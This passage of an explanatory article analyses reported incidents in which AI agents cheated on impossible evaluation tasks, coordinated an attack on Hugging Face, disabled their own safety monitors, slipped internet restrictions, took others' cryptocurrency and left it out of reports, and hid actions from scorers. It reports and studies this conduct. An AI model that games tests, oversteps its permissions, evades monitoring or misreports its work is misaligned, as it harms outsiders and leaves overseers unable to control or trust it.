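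The difficulty of the tasks seems to be a large part of why hundreds of agents attempted the attack. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93 percent were among the 198 that no model had ever solved. A task from that group was about 47 times as likely to come up as a task outside it. OpenAI also found that agents with a larger allowance for reasoning were more likely to join the board. This may be partly because an agent that runs longer has more time to come across the messages.

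OpenAI also found in its records that cheating had increased over the training runs that led to the models in the attack. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to get the original, copied it and received a reward, which made such behavior more likely. Attempts to probe off-limits parts of the system also increased during a training run for the research model. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio suggested a similar cause in a September essay. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* quotes his argument that a grading program that doesn't detect cheating will reward it.

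Brad Knox of the University of Texas at Austin and two coauthors looked at the scoring of the July test itself. They found that an agent received the same failing grade whether it admitted defeat or got caught cheating, as Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face* reports. Suppose that a pass is worth 1 and a failure 0, and that a cheat works with probability q. On an impossible task, honesty earns nothing and cheating earns q on average, so even a poor chance is worth taking. If the scorer also subtracts a penalty c when it detects a cheat, then

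average value of cheating = q − (1 − q) · c

A cheat that works half the time stops being worthwhile once the penalty c is above 1, but one that works 90 percent of the time remains worthwhile until c is above 9. A penalty also has the drawback of making it more valuable to hide the cheat, and at least 20 percent of the agents in the investigators' data had already shown interest in tampering with their transcripts.

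Knox thinks the scoring was probably one cause of the agents' behavior. But OpenAI ran ExploitGym to measure its models, not to train them, so the scores in July can't have taught them to cheat. The agents must have already learned to cheat during training, or worked out from the task what would count as a pass.

The optimization account better explains why the attack began. If the model had been less persistent or the tasks had been solvable, the agents would probably not have exploited OpenAI's security weaknesses. The security account better explains why the attack got so far and lasted so long. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI called the incident a failure of alignment as much as of security.

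The people involved can still be responsible even if optimization explains the agents' behavior. Developers control four conditions that, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *You Are Not the Target of AI Agents*, make unintended hacking more likely: the honest route is very hard or impossible, only the final answer counts, the agents have a wide range of tools, and the scoring ignores harm to outsiders.

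### Other incidents, by cause

An agent can cause harm without looking for a loophole if its test is misconfigured. An agent told to break into a practice target may attack a real one if the test lets it reach one. Anthropic disclosed a case of this kind on July 30. Anadolu Agency reported that Claude models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. Such a case is stronger evidence about the people who set up the test than about the agent, unless the agent could tell the target was real and carried on anyway.

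Anthropic disclosed more incidents on October 9. According to *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules* (Cross, 2026), the company's agents sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police, submitted a federal form after being told not to, and exploited a flaw in a state website to get data without paying. Exploiting the flaw looks like a shortcut, and submitting the form was disobedience. The false tip is harder to classify because it isn't obvious what score it could have improved.

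In two cases that OpenAI disclosed on October 20, agents took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring of their own behavior. The agents may have innocently misread the instructions. The Indian Express' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled safety monitors* reports that OpenAI has no satisfying explanation yet and is testing whether its models tend to avoid monitoring and then look for reasons to justify it.

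The remaining cases look more like the attack on Hugging Face, in that an agent met an obstacle and looked for a way past it. In July the UK AI Security Institute gave agents internet access and a hacking challenge, with some of the developers' safeguards turned off. The institute found 19 unauthorized actions against real people or projects, in 10 of 122 runs. One agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and used false identities to press its maintainer to accept the change. The maintainer refused, and the institute found that none of the 19 actions had caused harm.

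Those 19 actions occurred in only 10 of the 122 runs. If they had been distributed at random, they would have occurred in about 18. Apparently, either an agent that had overstepped once was more likely to do so again, or some runs gave agents more reason to overstep than others.

OpenAI described another case in October. During a training task in June, a model needed a small amount of cryptocurrency on a test network, where the coins have no monetary value. It couldn't get any the normal way, so it spent coins from someone else's account. Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical* reports that the model questioned in its reasoning whether this was ethical, decided that the owner had in effect abandoned the coins, and left their source out of its final report. OpenAI concluded that a model can act on its own judgment about harm instead of getting the owner's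 permission.

In a more serious case, a model downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds from a government website that had initially blocked it. Another AI model graded the work, marking some answers right and others wrong, but did not consistently flag the unauthorized download. Training would then reward some of the answers that the model got by breaking the rules, which is the problem Bengio described.

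OpenAI's September incident also happened during training. Press Trust of India reported that on September 20 an agent got around a restriction on its internet access and sent a query to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents probed American government websites. The agent that queried the chatbot was probably looking for help with its task, so this case would also belong with the searches.

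### Why the cases don't add up to a rate

The share of agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face depends heavily on which agents one counts. OpenAI has not published the exact number of agents in the test, but if there were 20,000, 6 percent of them found the message board and 3.5 percent took part in the attack. Among the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent joined in. The overall rate is low because agents rarely got into this situation, while the higher rate measures what they did once they were in it. The rate of 8 percent of runs in the British test is also hard to generalize, because the institute had deliberately removed protections that ordinary users' agents have.

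Outsiders also see only the incidents that a developer has noticed and chosen to publish. OpenAI's public list had 19 entries by mid-October. Most of these incidents happened in May or June, and the company found or published them months later. It discovered the cryptocurrency case on September 25, three months after it happened. California alleges in its lawsuit that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but made only 27 of these cases public, about a third at most.

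People have still drawn broad conclusions from the attack. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, said in November that the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI is close to zero. Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) points out that this is his personal estimate, and that measuring failures like the one at his company doesn't produce a rate for future catastrophes. For the same reason, the attack doesn't prove that catastrophe is likely.

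The case reports are also weak evidence about whether the agents had any lasting intent. Much of what Wijk and colleagues saw suggests a narrow aim. The agents tried to hide what they were doing mostly from the automated scorer and security software, and very rarely from people. One leading coordinator seems to have lost interest in Hugging Face when it found no connection to its own task. Agents often recognized that they were breaking the rules, and one explained why it would continue: "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." At least one agent refused to take part, but none alerted a human.

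In early experiments after the attack, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall by a factor of more than 100 when it gave them the instructions and software that it uses for customers. This is evidence against a fixed desire to break into things, but it doesn't show what the models would do in another unfamiliar setting or with more at stake.

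The investigation couldn't settle such questions. OpenAI set the dates and agreed on the scope with the investigators, who took no payment. The scope excluded how the behavior arose in training and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigators couldn't run new tests on the research model because OpenAI had closed off access to it. METR has called for investigations to trace this kind of behavior to particular training runs and check whether a developer's fixes address the cause. The Decoder reports that METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

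Wijk and colleagues also had far more text than three people could read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack, to search and summarize it. The model made mistakes that they didn't catch for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They didn't notice it lying to them, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed if it had.
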